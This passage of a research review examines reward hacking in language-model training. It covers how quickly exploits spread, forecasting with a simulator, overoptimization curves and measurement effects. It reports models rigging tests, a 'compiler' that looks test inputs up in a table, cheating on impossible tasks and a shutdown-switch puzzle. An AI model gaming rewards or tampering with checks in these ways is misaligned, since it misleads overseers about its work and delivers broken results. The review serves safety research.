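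*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a report by the training-infrastructure company Prime Intellect, describes 100-step runs in which Llama-3.2-1B wrote short texts under visible rules, such as using no commas and writing exactly five sentences. The reward was a weighted average of the score on those rules and a hidden bonus for including an unrelated word such as "silver". The word appeared in almost no rollouts at first, then rose to about half of them over roughly 20 steps, and kept spreading. One unnecessary word does little harm to a text, so these figures measure the spread of an exploit, not a fall in true reward.

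Prime Intellect also varied the difficulty of the visible task while keeping the bonus the same. When the model had to satisfy every rule to score anything, it almost never succeeded, and the hidden word reached half of rollouts in 38 steps. With only the easiest rule, the model had a perfect score from the start, and the word took 47 steps. With seven rules on which the model could keep improving gradually, it took 77 steps. The report gives only one figure per condition, so small gaps mean little given the variation that Deng and colleagues found. But the difference between 38 and 77 is large, and it agrees with the results of Wu and Tang. Hacking spreads sooner when honest work has stopped raising the reward, either because the task is too hard or because the model has already mastered it.

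That can make an obvious fix backfire. Prime Intellect added a rule against using the letter "v", which "silver" contains. Because many other words also contain "v", the rule made the visible task harder, and hacking became easier to trigger.

### How fast is the rise?

The experiments differ in length and in what the researchers supplied:

| Study | Length of run | Speed of the rise | What the researchers supplied |
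|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | About 230 steps on average | Onset varies with recipe and seed | A loophole |
| Wu and Tang | 200 steps | Successful hacks take over from about step 25 | Access to the tests |
| Khalifa and colleagues | About 625 steps | Exploitation within 100 steps in the susceptible models | A loophole and, for most hacking models, a few examples |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | 100 steps | From under 20% to about 95% within 30 steps | A bonus for a word |
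| Prime Intellect | 100 steps | From near zero to about half in roughly 20 steps | A bonus for a word |

The clearest measurements of speed come from the planted bonuses, where the main rise took between a fifth and a third of the run. These runs were short, so even a quick rise would fill a large share of them. A 30-step rise would take up 30% of a 100-step run but only about 5% of a 625-step run. Step counts are also hard to compare between runs, because steps can contain different numbers of rollouts and a higher learning rate makes each step change the model more. It is therefore safer to compare the rise with the rest of the same run than to look for a typical number of steps that would apply to other training.

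By that standard, the takeover can be abrupt without being instantaneous. In the records with intermediate measurements, the share of rollouts that hack passes through values such as 15%, 19% and 48%. The policy's probability of choosing a hack rises steeply but continuously. The strategies can still differ in kind, as they did between the first and second rounds of tampering that Wu and Tang observed. A simple growth model in which each success makes further successes more likely can produce this steep rise without any threshold in the policy's abilities.

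A developer who tests the model only every 50 steps could miss the entire rise in reward hacking. Checking every step takes little extra effort if the hack is easy to detect, because training already produces the rollouts. Checking is much harder when the hack looks like good work.

These studies can't show how common sudden onsets are in ordinary training, because they used environments built to make hacking likely. Slower declines also occur. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and experiments with learned reward models often find smooth curves.

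### Can the onset be forecast?

The simplest forecast uses the frequency of the exploit before training. Prime Intellect tested this with a separate task, an open-ended story about an ancient forest, and rewarded a different word in each run:

| Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half contained it |
|---|---|
| 0.16% | More than 100 |
| 0.31% | 45 |
| 0.47% | 44 |
| 1.56% | 18 |
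| 7.81% | 11 |

Rarity delayed the exploit but did not prevent it, since even the rarest word had reached 47.7% by step 100. The lowest percentages are rough, because they are exactly what one, two and three appearances in 640 stories would give, but the overall trend is clear.

This can be true even though Deng and colleagues found that the initial hacking rate does not determine the onset. Prime Intellect kept the model and the task fixed and changed only the word, so frequency was almost the only thing that varied. Deng and colleagues compared starting policies that may also differ in how well they solve the problems honestly and in how easily a hack on one problem spreads to others. Initial frequency helps predict which of several exploits a given model will pick up first, but it is much less useful for comparing different models or recipes.

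To include the rest of the recipe, Deng and colleagues built a simulator called SimHack. It contains no language model. For each training problem, it keeps the probabilities of three outcomes: a correct solution, a hack, or anything else. At each simulated step it draws a batch of outcomes at random for the problems scheduled at that point, then updates the probabilities according to what came up. In outline, the update is

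$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t),$$

where $S_t$ is the table of probabilities at step $t$, $B_t$ is the batch of outcomes, and $\odot$ means multiplying the tables entry by entry. The symbol $\propto$ means that the results are rescaled so that the three probabilities for each problem add up to one. The factor $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens what the model already tends to do. The term $\beta$ adds new tendencies, including on problems that were not in the batch. Without it, hacking could never begin on a problem where its probability was zero, because multiplying zero by anything leaves zero. (The working version applies the same kind of update to the logarithms of the odds, and it smooths the changes from step to step.)

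SimHack learns $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from real training runs. In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model on a single recipe. They then measured how the 4-billion-parameter model behaved before training and simulated eight recipes for it, 100 times each. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for predictions from five real runs of the same recipe.

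The simulation can be more accurate than the real runs because the median of five runs is a noisy estimate, and the simulator can average over many more. For one recipe, with a lower learning rate, both methods had an error of exactly zero, probably because none of its runs reached the onset and all would therefore be recorded as ending at the last step. Without that recipe, the average errors rise to 12.9% and 26.9%, but the comparison stays much the same.

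SimHack also ranks recipes well by when hacking begins. The correlation between its predicted order and the actual order was 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.67 for predictions from the five real runs. Its advantage is smaller for the earliest onsets. In predicting the point by which a fifth of runs have begun to hack, SimHack had a loss of 7.9%, compared with 8.3% for the real runs. A cautious developer would care most about that point, because it indicates how long training can continue at modest risk.

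Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to pick four problem orderings that it predicted would delay hacking, and trained real models on them. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orderings, and the models solved 4.7% more problems honestly, in relative terms, before it began. The standard orderings included easy-first and one that put the most hackable problems at the start, so the average gain over a random order may be smaller. A better ordering also leaves the loophole in place, so it gives the developer more useful training only if someone stops the run before hacking takes over.

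Such a forecast requires a great deal of prior knowledge. The reference runs must use the same pool of problems and the same loophole, and somebody must have a detector that recognizes the hack. SimHack can therefore estimate when an exploit will spread under a new recipe only if an earlier run has revealed that exploit. These requirements limit the method more than its compute needs, which are modest. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, roughly as much as three runs of the larger model.

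To predict the onset of hacking, a developer would need a warning sign inside the run itself. Prime Intellect found that the variance of the hidden bonus across rollouts peaked within two steps of the word becoming established. But the variance of any yes-or-no outcome is greatest when it happens half the time, so this peak confirms the takeover but does little to predict it. Wu and Tang measured how strongly the model's internal activity matched the idea of taking a shortcut. Their score separates hacks from other rollouts with an AUROC of 97%, but it rises with the hacking rate rather than before it.

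*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) describes an ability that models learn from a proxy before any hacking is visible: they can judge whether an answer is correct and predict whether the proxy will accept it. A model with both skills could recognize wrong answers that the proxy would still reward, so testing for these skills might give some early warning.

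The most consistent warning sign in the other experiments is a stall in honest progress. Honest progress stalled as hacking began in the puzzle runs, and making honest reward scarcer made hacking start earlier in the LeetCode runs. Developers can sometimes detect a stall by keeping a set of tests that the model cannot touch. A stall indicates higher risk but does not predict the step at which hacking will begin. With reinforcement learning alone, six of the eight models in the puzzle experiment never learned to use the exploit.

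## When is the change gradual, and how much depends on the measure?

The best-known evidence that reward hacking can set in gradually comes from work on learned reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimized language models against these proxies and found that the true reward climbs, levels off and then declines along a smooth curve. Their models are small and old by now, but later studies of overoptimization still start from these curves.

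### A smooth rise and fall

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, because collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxies, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the labels. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model. This setup makes the true reward easy to measure, but it leaves out any difference between the gold model's scores and what people want.

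They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to each prompt and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy reward, so the model itself never changes. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model. To put both on a common scale, they measured how far the optimized policy $\pi$ had moved from the starting policy $\pi_0$, using the KL divergence

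$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

This is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy favors answers that used to be unlikely. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Gao and colleagues wrote the gain in average true reward as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

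The constants $a$ and $b$ are positive and take different values in the two formulas. Roughly, $a$ sets how quickly optimization helps at first, and $b$ sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce that benefit later. Gao and colleagues attribute $b$ mostly to answers drifting away from those the proxy was trained on.

Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak. For best-of-n, $a - 2bd = 0$, so the peak is at $d = a/2b$ and its height is $a^2/4b$. (One chart in the paper mislabels $a/2b$ as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, $a - b\log d - b = 0$, so the peak is at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and its height is $b$ times that distance.

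Suppose that $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$ for best-of-n. The KL divergence follows from the number of answers, as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives:

| Answers per prompt | KL divergence | $d$ | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

The gain peaks at 147 answers. Someone who samples 1,000 loses only 5% of it, and it takes 24 million to lose it all.

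Reinforcement learning moves the policy faster, but the decline is still gradual. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root, $d$, grows roughly in proportion to the steps. Under their formula, a run that peaks at step 100 would keep 99.5% of its gain at step 110, 89% at step 150 and 61% at step 200, and would lose all of it by about step 272. A developer who could measure the true reward would have plenty of time to stop training.

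Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then used it to correctly predict the curve up to 60,000. They chose the reinforcement learning formula after trying several others, and it can't be right near the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. Still, the constants in both formulas vary smoothly with the size of the proxy, so a designer can estimate the peak for a proxy before training it.

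This experiment did have a threshold in the amount of training data. Proxies of every size barely beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and improved with more data after that.

Gao and colleagues also tried a larger language model, with 6 billion parameters. Its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller model's, and the gap between proxy and true reward was almost the same. The traffic agents, by contrast, began to block the ramp as they grew. However, a comparison of two sizes only a factor of five apart could easily miss a threshold, and Gao and colleagues describe this part of their work as brief.

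### What an average can hide

These curves are averages over many prompts. For a single prompt, the true reward moves in jumps, because each new top answer by proxy reward replaces the previous one. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers by proxy reward was a sponge, with a true reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a confused sentence about a tornado, at −0.34. The best of 3,000 was a bore hole, at 0.27, and the best of 30,000 was a pothole, at 0.55. The proxy reward never fell as the number of answers grew. The averaged curves are smooth because these jumps happen at different points for different prompts.

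Plotting results against KL divergence can also hide a sudden change. KL divergence measures how much behavior has changed, so an agent that switched abruptly would jump along the horizontal axis, and a curve drawn through the points on either side of the jump could look smooth. Ruling this out requires checking how the divergence grows during training. Gao and colleagues plotted it against training steps and found that it rose steadily, so the decline they observed was also gradual in training time.

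A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a small change in behavior either, as Gao and colleagues point out. An exploit can go from 0.1% of answers to half of them with a divergence of as little as 2.8 nats, less than the 4 nats at the peak in the example above. Reinforcement learning also uses far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a designer can infer little about the right limit for one method from a limit that suits the other.

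Gao and colleagues saw gradual hacking in models that were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They warned that more capable models might bring "phase changes that break the trends seen in this paper".

### What later work changed

The same pattern appears in direct alignment algorithms, which train a language model directly on comparisons between answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences between the model's answers and those in the dataset as the true reward, and found that this reward also rises and then falls. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The evidence for a smooth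 rise and fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular equation.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. If a policy has a KL budget of $K$ and can learn from $M$ comparisons, they prove that

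$$\text{gain} \leq \sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The term in $K$ limits how much a policy can gain by moving that far from its starting point, even with access to every true reward. The other term reflects how much the policy can learn from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt, and a policy can do no better than choose the best of these. Once $K$ exceeds the second term, moving further from the starting policy cannot raise the limit and may only exploit the proxy's errors.

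To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ between 600 and 300,000, and recorded the highest true reward each one reached. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, the predicted curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain here too. Improvement is slow either way, since 500 times as much data raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

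Like Gao and colleagues, they found no sudden collapse. But their experiments only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, and this kind of optimization may be less likely than others to cause one.

### Why a turning point is not a jump

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) set out to prove that the average true reward has at most one turning point as optimization gets stronger. Their theorem covers methods with a single setting that controls the strength of optimization, such as n in best-of-n. It assumes that the true reward is bounded and that turning up the setting steadily shifts probability toward answers with higher proxy rewards. Under these conditions, the average true reward rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. They call the third pattern reward hacking and the fourth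 "reward grokking".

As stated, the theorem claims too much. Suppose an answer has a true reward of 1 if its proxy reward lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and 0 otherwise. Under best-of-n, the average true reward is

$$0.9^n - 0.5^n + 1 - 0.9999^n.$$

This rises from 0.40 at $n = 1$ to 0.60 at $n = 3$, falls below 0.01 around $n = 65$, and rises again to 0.63 by $n = 10{,}000$. It has two turning points, although the example meets every condition. The proof wrongly applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with $n$. For best-of-n, the conclusion does hold if the true reward has at most one peak as the proxy reward increases. That covers the simplest kind of flawed proxy, which is reliable up to some score and misleading beyond it.

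A single turning point is useful in practice because one can search for it. Khalaf and colleagues provide an algorithm that does this, using a sample of answers with known true rewards. If the true reward has several peaks and troughs, the search could settle on the wrong turning point.

Even a unique turning point doesn't determine how quickly the true reward falls afterwards, and in best-of-n the true reward can't jump. The chance that the selected answer falls below a given percentile $u$ of proxy reward is $u^n$, where $n$ is the number of answers sampled. Doubling $n$ lowers this chance by $u^n - u^{2n}$, which is at most ¼, so it can change the average true reward by at most a quarter of the distance between its worst and best possible values. A rare exploit also spreads gradually. If it wins whenever it appears among the candidates, $n$ must grow roughly 58-fold for its share of selected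 answers to rise from 5% to 95%, however rare it was initially.

Other kinds of optimization have no such limit. During reinforcement learning, each successful hack can make the next one more likely, and a larger network may learn a policy that a smaller one never tried. A single edit can also raise a score sharply. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a prompt change that adopted an automated judge's preferred vocabulary. The pass rate for explanation matching rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same. The smooth curves from best-of-n are therefore good evidence about selection among fixed answers, but weaker evidence about training.

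### Can the measure create the jump?

Some apparent jumps come from the way researchers keep score. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, make this argument about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as language models grow. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word) and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{20}$:

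| Accuracy per token | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A steady improvement in the left column looks like a sudden jump in the right column. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored arithmetic answers by how many tokens were wrong, the apparent jumps became smooth improvements. They also note that a small test can make a low success rate look like zero, and that testing only a few large models leaves gaps in the curve.

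This is a serious challenge to claims about sudden hacking, but it does not apply equally to all the evidence. Commute time, the true reward in the traffic task, has no pass mark. If an agent blocks the ramp in a share $q$ of rollouts, its average commute is $(1-q)$ times the commute when merging plus $q$ times the commute when blocking, which is linear in $q$. A slow rise in blocking would therefore lower true reward equally slowly, so a sudden fall implies that behavior changed suddenly too. A longer simulation deepens the fall, because a stranded car keeps adding delay until the end, but it does not change the range of network sizes over which the fall happens.

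The compounding may also be part of the task. If merging requires twenty correct actions in a row, a small loss of skill at each one could sharply reduce how often the car merges. That drop would be real, because the car fails to merge even if it gets nineteen of the actions right.

A 50% cut-off for the onset of hacking can't make a rise look steeper than it is, and researchers could show how steep the rise is by also reporting when hacking passes 10% and 90%. Some experiments report the share of rollouts with hacking directly. In the one that rewarded the word "absolutely", that share rose from 3% to 95%, which no cut-off can explain.

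But the definition of a hack can also be all-or-nothing. Suppose a working exploit has five steps and the agent succeeds at each with the same probability. As that probability rises from 30% to 60% to 90%, the share of working exploits goes from 0.2% to 8% to 59%. A researcher who counts only working exploits would see almost none and then a sharp rise, even though the number of completed steps grows steadily. This is a good reason to log failed attempts, although they can also mislead, as they did in the LeetCode runs where attempts fell before successful hacks rose.

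Gaps between network sizes are a weaker explanation for the original phase transitions than they might seem. If each network is about 1.6 times as large as the one before, a decline spread over a tenfold increase in size would be visible across about five networks. The gaps can hide the intermediate stages of a rapid change, but they can't make a gradual change look sudden. Random variation between training runs remains the more worrying alternative explanation.

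Those who argue that the change is sudden can also reply that a smooth measure is often easiest to find after the jump. Per-token accuracy gives warning of a breakthrough only if someone is already tracking it and knows what level matters. For hacking, the developer would have to know which steps make up an exploit that no one has seen yet. Some jumps also remain under a continuous measure, as the clustered training runs described earlier show. A change that passes through intermediate values can still do harm, because if it is steep enough, the proofs that refitting settles down may no longer apply.

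### Do stronger language models hack more?

All of this assumes that hacking increases with optimization, whether slowly or suddenly. But across language models, whether hacking rises or falls with general capability depends on the measure.

*SpecBench* gives a coding agent a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. For a database, one test might check joining tables and another grouping rows. Hidden tests then combine these features, as real users would, without adding any new requirement. The measure of hacking is the gap

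$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}},$$

where each $s$ is the share of tests passed. Stronger models have smaller gaps. However, nearly all the models pass nearly all the visible tests, so $\Delta$ is close to the share of hidden tests that a model fails. To a large extent, the trend simply means that stronger models write better software.

The gap also combines different kinds of failure. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table, which is plainly an exploit. Others built features that worked separately but failed to share data. An honest programmer could make that mistake, but passing the visible tests still overstates the program's quality.

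A model that is better at the job hacks less on this measure, but giving an agent more search, and so more chances to raise its score, may not reduce hacking. *SpecBench* also lets agents keep revising their programs, under three strategies for choosing which version to develop. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a gap of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points under all three. Further revision did not reliably close the gap, and the largest gaps often grew.

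*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters existing coding tasks so that the tests contradict the written instructions. A program can pass only by violating the instructions, so the pass rate measures how often models cheat. Stronger models generally cheated more, and GPT-5 cheated on about three-quarters of the tasks in one version of the benchmark.

These results are compatible because a hacking rate depends on at least three things: how often the model can solve the task honestly, how inclined it is to cheat when it can't, and how often its attempts to cheat work. Suppose a model always tries honest work first. Its hacking rate is then

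$$(1 - \text{honest success}) \times \text{inclination} \times \text{ability to hack}.$$

Some invented numbers show how the ranking of two models can reverse:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Solves an ordinary task honestly | 20% | 90% |
| Tries to cheat if it can't | 30% | 60% |
| Succeeds when it tries | 40% | 95% |
| Hacks ordinary tasks | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Hacks impossible tasks | 12% | 57% |

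The stronger model is more inclined and more able to cheat, but it hacks less on ordinary tasks because it rarely needs to. As the tasks get harder, it solves fewer of them honestly and its hacking rate approaches 57%. This may partly explain why gaps in *SpecBench* grow with the size of the program. The calculation would understate hacking by a model that takes shortcuts even when it could do the work.

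Inclination is the hardest of the three to observe. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted a set of small grid puzzles into text. The agent collects an observed reward, while a hidden reward measures how well it did what the designers wanted. In one puzzle, the agent can take a shortcut through a forbidden area when no supervisor is present. GPT-4.1-mini scored 14.8 on the observed reward and 0.4 on the hidden one, and the newer GPT-5-mini scored 28.1 and 13.4. The gap between the two rewards hardly changed, from 14.4 to 14.7, so a researcher would see progress in the hidden reward but not in the gap.

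Another puzzle tests whether an agent will let itself be switched off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a high hidden reward of 41.3, but its written reasoning shows that it walked straight into the switch-off tile because it mistook the tile for an object to pick up. Confusion can therefore produce a good score. It can also produce a bad one, because the prompts did not state the goal of each puzzle. When Çağatan and Zhao told another model that its task in a boat race was to complete laps, the model's hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0.

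Misunderstanding doesn't explain everything, though. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models on the observed reward, which widened the gap between the two rewards. The pattern held from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, with no sign of a size threshold.

How capable a model appears can depend on how evaluators score its cheating. METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR does not regard these figures as robust.

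Part of that 24-fold range comes from the 50% cut-off. If success falls slowly as tasks get longer, a modest change in the success rate greatly changes the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If success fell by five percentage points with each doubling of task length, reclassifying about 23% of attempts would move the horizon from 11.3 hours to 270. Counting cheating as success measures the ability to pass the test by any means, while counting it as failure measures how often the model did the work. Neither measures how often the model could have done the work honestly, because an attempt that ends in an exploit doesn't show whether an honest one would have succeeded.

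## Why can a steady increase in optimization change behavior suddenly?

As an agent's abilities gradually improve, its behavior can change abruptly in at least three ways, though only some of them produce a true jump. An exploit can begin to earn more reward than honest work. A rare exploit can spread quickly once the agent finds it during training. An exploit can also require a minimum level of precision, perception or planning that the agent didn't have before.

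### When an exploit overtakes honest work

As an illustration, suppose that an agent can either do a task honestly or attempt an exploit. Honest work earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. The exploit succeeds with probability $q$, earning a proxy reward of 2 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and its true reward is always 0. On average it earns $2q$, so an agent that picks the better-paid option switches when $q$ passes 0.5:

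| Chance that the exploit succeeds | Better-paid option | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Honest work | 1 | 1 |
| 0.49 | Honest work | 1 | 1 |
| 0.51 | Exploit | 1.02 | 0 |
| 0.70 | Exploit | 1.40 | 0 |

As $q$ increases from 0.49 to 0.51, the proxy reward rises by 2% and the true reward falls to zero. The best available proxy reward is the larger of 1 and $2q$, which starts to rise at 0.5 but never jumps, so a developer who watches only the proxy sees a slight improvement. Watching the agent's behavior wouldn't warn the developer either, because the agent works honestly whether its exploit would succeed 10% or 49% of the time. Directly testing how well the agent can carry out the exploit would show the difference.

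The traffic agents' switch from merging to blocking fits this pattern, but the gradual decline in the glucose task does not, because the insulin dose with the highest reward can change in small steps.

The ranking can also change because honest work earns less reward. In the LeetCode experiments of Deng and colleagues and of Wu and Tang, code earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing, whether it passed the real tests or rigged ones, so the approach that passed more often earned more. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, even a hack that works only 5% of the time earns more on average. This is one reason models could return to hacking when honest attempts rarely succeed.

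Real agents rarely switch at one exact point, because training usually leaves some randomness in their choices. Suppose training adds a bonus for varied behavior, with weight $c$. The best policy then attempts the exploit with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2q-1)/c}}.$$

With $c = 0.1$, this probability rises from 10% to 90% as $q$ goes from 0.39 to 0.61. With $c = 0.01$, it rises by the same amount between 0.489 and 0.511. The true reward falls steeply but continuously in both cases, and only an agent with no such bonus changes discontinuously.

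### The best policy sits at a corner

The same switch has a geometric explanation. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Multiplying each of these frequencies by the reward for that action in that situation and adding the results gives the policy's total reward. In a task with finitely many situations and actions, the possible frequencies form a flat-sided shape whose corners are policies that never randomize. Because total reward is a linear function of the frequencies, it always reaches its maximum at a corner, though other points may tie.

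In the example above, the shape is a line with "always work honestly" at one end, "always exploit" at the other, and mixtures of the two in between. The proxy reward changes at a constant rate along the line, so one of the ends is always at least as good as any mixture. When $q$ passes 0.5, the slope reverses and the best policy switches to the other end.

However, increasing optimization against a fixed proxy does not by itself make the policy leap between corners. Suppose that a cleaning robot decides each day whether to vacuum and whether to spray perfume. The proxy pays 2 for vacuuming and 1 for perfume, while the owner values vacuuming at 1 and perfume at −0.5. The robot starts by doing each on half of all days, then changes its habits in whatever direction raises the proxy fastest:

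| Stage | Vacuums | Sprays perfume | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Vacuuming reaches its limit | 100% | 75% | 2.75 | 0.625 |
| End | 100% | 100% | 3 | 0.5 |

At first the robot both vacuums more and uses more perfume, and the true reward rises because the extra vacuuming outweighs the extra perfume. Once the robot vacuums every day, only more perfume can raise the proxy, and the true reward begins to fall. Reaching the limit on vacuuming therefore creates a turning point, but not a sudden jump in behavior.

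Behavior can jump when the proxy changes gradually. Suppose the designer slowly lowers the proxy reward for spraying perfume. At 0.01, the policy that maximizes the proxy still sprays every day, and at −0.01 it never sprays, so the true reward jumps from 0.5 to 1. Karwowski and colleagues show a similar change in a task with two situations and two actions, where the policy "snaps to a different endpoint" once the angle between proxy and true reward passes a critical value. They varied the proxy, not the agent's abilities.

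Greater ability can have the same effect as a change of proxy if it changes the average reward for each behavior. Raising the exploit's success rate from 49% to 51% increases its average reward, as would raising the reward for success. In this geometry, a sudden switch can therefore happen under a fixed proxy, but only if the agent gets better at the exploit or gains new options. Optimizing harder with the same abilities changes the policy continuously.

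In their main experiment, Karwowski and colleagues tested whether the true reward rises and then falls as an agent optimizes a proxy harder. They generated four kinds of small environment, including grid mazes, and made proxies by blending the true reward with another random reward in different proportions. They increased optimization by reducing the randomness in the agent's choices. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 cases. They measured how far it fell, as the difference between its highest and final values, but not how steeply. The result is good evidence that turning points are common in such tasks, but little evidence about whether reward hacking starts suddenly.

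They also derive a rule for stopping before the decline, based on how much proxy reward the agent gains per unit of change in its policy. This gain never increases along the path of steepest improvement. If the angle between proxy and true reward is at most $\theta$, training should stop when the gain falls below $\sin\theta$ times its largest possible value. In the perfume example, the angle is about 53° and the threshold is 1.79. The robot gains 2.24 per unit at first and only 1 after the bend, so training stops at the bend. The rule prevented every decline in their experiments, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It also requires an upper bound on $\theta$, which a designer who cannot observe the true reward may not have.

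*The Policy Cliff* (2025) argues that trying to patch an incomplete reward can cause discontinuous shifts in behavior. One of its examples is OpenAI's o3-mini, a language model that learned to tamper with tests in almost 80% of attempts under a weak grader but not under one that penalized tampering. Comparing two graders cannot show whether behavior changes abruptly between them, and tampering under the weak grader grew progressively during training.

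The argument so far concerns the best policy, which training often fails to find. Skalse and colleagues note that better optimization can therefore change behavior unexpectedly. In Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, better optimization led to a cartwheel that scored so far above earlier policies that it broke the simulator. Hacking can start without any change in the ranking when training finds an exploit that would have scored well all along.

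### A rare exploit that spreads

Once training has found a profitable exploit, each success makes further successes more likely. A simple equation for this process is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = k\,x(1-x),$$

where $x$ is the share of rollouts that use the exploit, $t$ is the number of training steps and $k$ is the speed of growth. Growth is slow at first because few rollouts supply examples to reinforce, and slow at the end because few honest rollouts remain to be converted. With $k = 0.1$, the equation gives:

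| Share at the start | Steps to 10% | Steps to half | Steps to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 24 | 46 | 68 |
| 0.001 | 47 | 69 | 91 |
| 0.000001 | 116 | 138 | 160 |

An exploit that starts a thousand times rarer takes only twice as long to reach half of all rollouts. The exploit's share rises steeply but continuously, going from 10% to 90% in about 44 steps in every row, so starting rarer delays the rise without making it more gradual.

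*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) shows how such an equation can arise. It treats a language model as a mixture of fixed policies and assumes that training changes only their weights. Under natural-gradient training, which measures each update by how much it changes the probabilities, a policy's weight grows at a rate proportional to the weight times the amount by which the policy's reward exceeds the average. With two policies, this is the equation above, where $k$ is the difference between their rewards.

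They also built a model that behaves much like such a mixture by teaching Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to answer as either "Alice" or "Bob". Alice answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, and Bob does the reverse. After reinforcement learning on questions labeled A, the model always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on those questions and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labeled B. Training can therefore make a capability seem to vanish by changing which existing behavior the model uses. Because the two personas began at about 50% each, the experiment does not test how a rare behavior spreads.

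Ordinary gradient training gives a different equation. For two policies, the formulas of Barzdukas and colleagues imply

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 2k\,x^2(1-x)^2,$$

which makes a rare exploit grow much more slowly at the start. With $k = 0.1$ and a starting share of 0.001, reaching half takes about 5,060 steps and the rise from 10% to 90% takes about 133. The wait is so long that the takeover looks even more sudden by comparison.

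Prime Intellect's experiment with rewarded words allows a rough comparison. If both equations are scaled to match the most common word, they predict these times to reach half of all stories:

| Share before training | Measured steps | Natural gradient | Ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 47 |
| 0.47% | 44 | 24 | 147 |
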